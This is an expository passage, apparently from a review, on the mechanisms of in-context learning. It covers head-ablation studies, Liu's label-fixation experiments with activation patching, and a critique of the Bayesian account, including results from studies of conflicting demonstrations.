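They gave the model eight demonstrations from each of seven datasets and switched off the 3% of heads that ranked highest on one score or the other. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10%, but accuracy dropped by about 30%. So the model could lose most of its ability to choose the right label while still usually answering with one of the available labels.

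Yang and colleagues then scrambled the letters of each input in the demonstrations, so that "I like it" became, for example, "tkl iieI". A model can't learn a mapping from such text, and switching off the learning heads now made little difference, while switching off the recognition heads still greatly reduced performance. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones, the recognition heads they had found with the original labels mattered much less.

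Their "task recognition" is narrower than the ability Pan and colleagues had in mind. A model that limits its answers to "positive" and "negative" but picks between them at random has recognised the label set, but not sentiment classification as a task to which it can apply its prior knowledge of reviews. Much of that knowledge must contribute to the learning score, because a head can favour the right label without having learned anything from the demonstrations.

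The recognition heads attended more to the labels in the demonstrations, but the learning heads attended mostly to the new input, so they may be classifying its sentiment from prior knowledge. However, switching off the learning heads also lowered accuracy when the labels were arbitrary, and prior knowledge alone can't supply an arbitrary label. The results are therefore good evidence that models identify the set of possible labels and choose among them separately, but weaker evidence that the learning heads learn new mappings from inputs to labels.

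Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. The study also helps explain why researchers had credited these heads with both correct and false answers. Yang and colleagues found that the strongest 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, in about the top 20% for recognition but only the top 50% for learning. These heads seem mainly to make the demonstrated labels more probable as a group, which helps whether or not the labels are paired with the right inputs.

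### Eight identical labels

If some heads promote whatever labels the prompt contains, a prompt with only one label should be especially misleading. Liu tested this in May 2026 with six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. In the main task, the models read short descriptions of animals and had to answer "dog" or "cat". The correct answer was always "dog", but all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat". The table compares accuracy, in per cent, under these labels and under balanced labels.

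| Model | Balanced labels | Eight identical labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53 | 0 |
| Pythia-1B | 56 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86 | 0 |

Liu calls this fixation. The most convincing case is Qwen3-8B, which did well with balanced labels but scored 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and one was "dog", and 0% when all eight were "cat". Even with balanced labels, the accuracy of several other models varied greatly between draws of demonstrations. Identical labels had similar effects on the sentiment, temperature and size tasks, and on a version of the animal task with four possible answers.

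The effect is partly a general bias toward the label in the prompt. When Liu used calibration to correct this bias in Pythia-1B, accuracy with identical labels rose from 0% to 60% on the animal task and from 0% to 100% on arithmetic, but stayed at 0% on a negation task.

Another test used nonsense labels. When all eight demonstrations had the label "foo", four models gave "foo" a probability of more than 92%. When the labels varied among "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", the models gave those five words a combined probability of 42–67%, and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that a model treats the labels in the prompt as a complete list of possible answers.

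Liu used activation patching to find where this happens. The method replaces part of a model's activity during one prompt with its activity during another.

1. Run the model on a prompt with balanced labels and save the output of the attention heads at the last token.
2. Run it on the same test item with eight "cat" labels, but replace the output of the heads in chosen layers with the saved one.
3. Measure how much closer the answer gets to the one with balanced labels.

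The measure is

recovery = (P(dog) after patching − P(dog) with identical labels) / (P(dog) with balanced labels − P(dog) with identical labels).

In Pythia-1B, the average probability of "dog" was 0.048 when the demonstration labels were identical and 0.443 when they were balanced. Patching layers 7, 10 and 11 raised the identical-label probability to 0.431. Liu reports a recovery of 98.4%, with a confidence interval from 84% to 112%.

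The 98.4% recovery doesn't show that these layers cause 98.4% of the problem, because the patch brings in activity from a prompt in which the model was more inclined to say "dog" and may simply carry that answer over. The choice of layers does matter, since the average recovery across all 560 sets of three layers was only 18%. But switching off the heads that seemed most responsible didn't reduce fixation, and it made the model worse with balanced labels. Patching the three layers is therefore enough to restore the answer, but they aren't a separate part that someone could remove to fix the model. In Llama-3.2-1B, reaching 89% recovery took five layers.

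### Whether fixation refutes the Bayesian account

Liu claims that these results are inconsistent with the Bayesian account of in-context learning. The identical labels don't support this claim because, as Liu concedes, they are strong evidence for a task with a constant answer. Suppose a reader expects "dog" and "cat" equally often and sees "cat" eight times. The chance of that is 1 in 256, but it is certain if the rule is to always answer "cat". Even a reader who initially thought the constant rule 100 times less likely would now favour it. The argument is strongest if some of the descriptions plainly fit dogs, because if all eight described cats, the labels would fit both accurate labelling and the constant rule.

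The claim rests more on the nonsense labels. Liu argues that "foo", "bar" and the other nonsense labels correspond to no coherent task, so a Bayesian learner should treat them as uninformative and go back to sensible answers such as "dog". But the labels do give information about which words count as answers, and all eight demonstrations support the hypothesis "reply with one of these odd words". A person who saw eight descriptions followed by nonsense words would probably expect another nonsense word next, even without knowing which one.

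The probability of "dog" may also be low because the nonsense labels failed to raise it, rather than because they suppressed it. In the version with four animals, three of the models gave the right answer a probability of 0.2% or less with no demonstrations, although they still ranked it above the other animals in 80–95% of cases. A base model given only a description is unlikely to continue with a single animal name. Demonstrations normally make that kind of continuation more likely, but those with nonsense labels don't.

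The models also don't treat the labels as a complete list. With varied nonsense labels, they gave between a third and more than half of the probability to words outside the set. When the demonstrations used "cat", "bird" and "fish" but never "dog", Llama-3.2-1B still gave "dog" a probability of 0.35 for the right items, and Qwen3-8B gave it 0.41. Pythia-1B gave it only 0.04. The Llama and Qwen models seem to have inferred that the answer should be an animal, as one would expect if they were using the examples to work out the task.

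Liu also argues from the logit lens. With identical labels, the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B favoured "dog" on nearly every item, and the later layers changed the answer to "cat". According to the paper, no Bayesian calculation would find the correct answer and then discard it. However, the Bayesian account describes how a model's answers depend on the prompt, not the order in which its layers work. To follow flipped labels, for example, a model may first have to judge the true sentiment and then reverse it. The measurement is also a problem because the main tests scored only items whose answer was "dog". The middle layers would look nearly perfect even if they favoured "dog" for any description.

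The study has one author and tests small base models on few items per task. It provides little evidence about larger models or the ones people normally use. When Liu gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the same material in the chat format it was trained on, the gap between balanced and identical labels shrank to 18 points.

Kossen and colleagues found that later labels count for more, as did Liu. This is better evidence against a simple Bayesian account, because order shouldn't matter if each demonstration is independent evidence for one fixed rule. Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text and found that rearranging the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. Those models were designed to come close to the theory's assumptions, so even in favourable conditions a trained model only approximates the ideal calculation.

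Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested how much one incorrect demonstration lowers accuracy. They chose tasks that models can't do without demonstrations, such as working out which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for, or what invented words like "blimontar glemorax" mean. They made one demonstration follow a different rule from the others. Across four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. It still fell with eight demonstrations, seven of them correct.

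In the arithmetic task, when the bad demonstration turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer usually followed that demonstration's rule (81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B). This suggests the models had inferred a rule from the one demonstration that disagreed with the other seven. A reader who started with no preference between the two rules and thought each demonstration only 60% reliable would still favour the majority by about 11 to 1. How much the bad demonstration lowered accuracy also depended on its position in the prompt, although every demonstration carried the same amount of evidence.

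The plateau that Kossen and colleagues found with flipped labels is another difficulty. In the worked example, each additional flipped label is more evidence for the flipped task, so enough of them should make the reader almost certain of it.

A Bayesian account can accommodate some of this behavior. A reader who thinks the rule might change partway through the prompt would reasonably give more weight to recent demonstrations, and a reader who thinks the labels might be random would be slower to accept a strange rule. But each added assumption makes the account harder to refute. A fair test would estimate a model's starting odds and the weight it gives to labels from one set of prompts, then use those estimates to predict its answers to another set.
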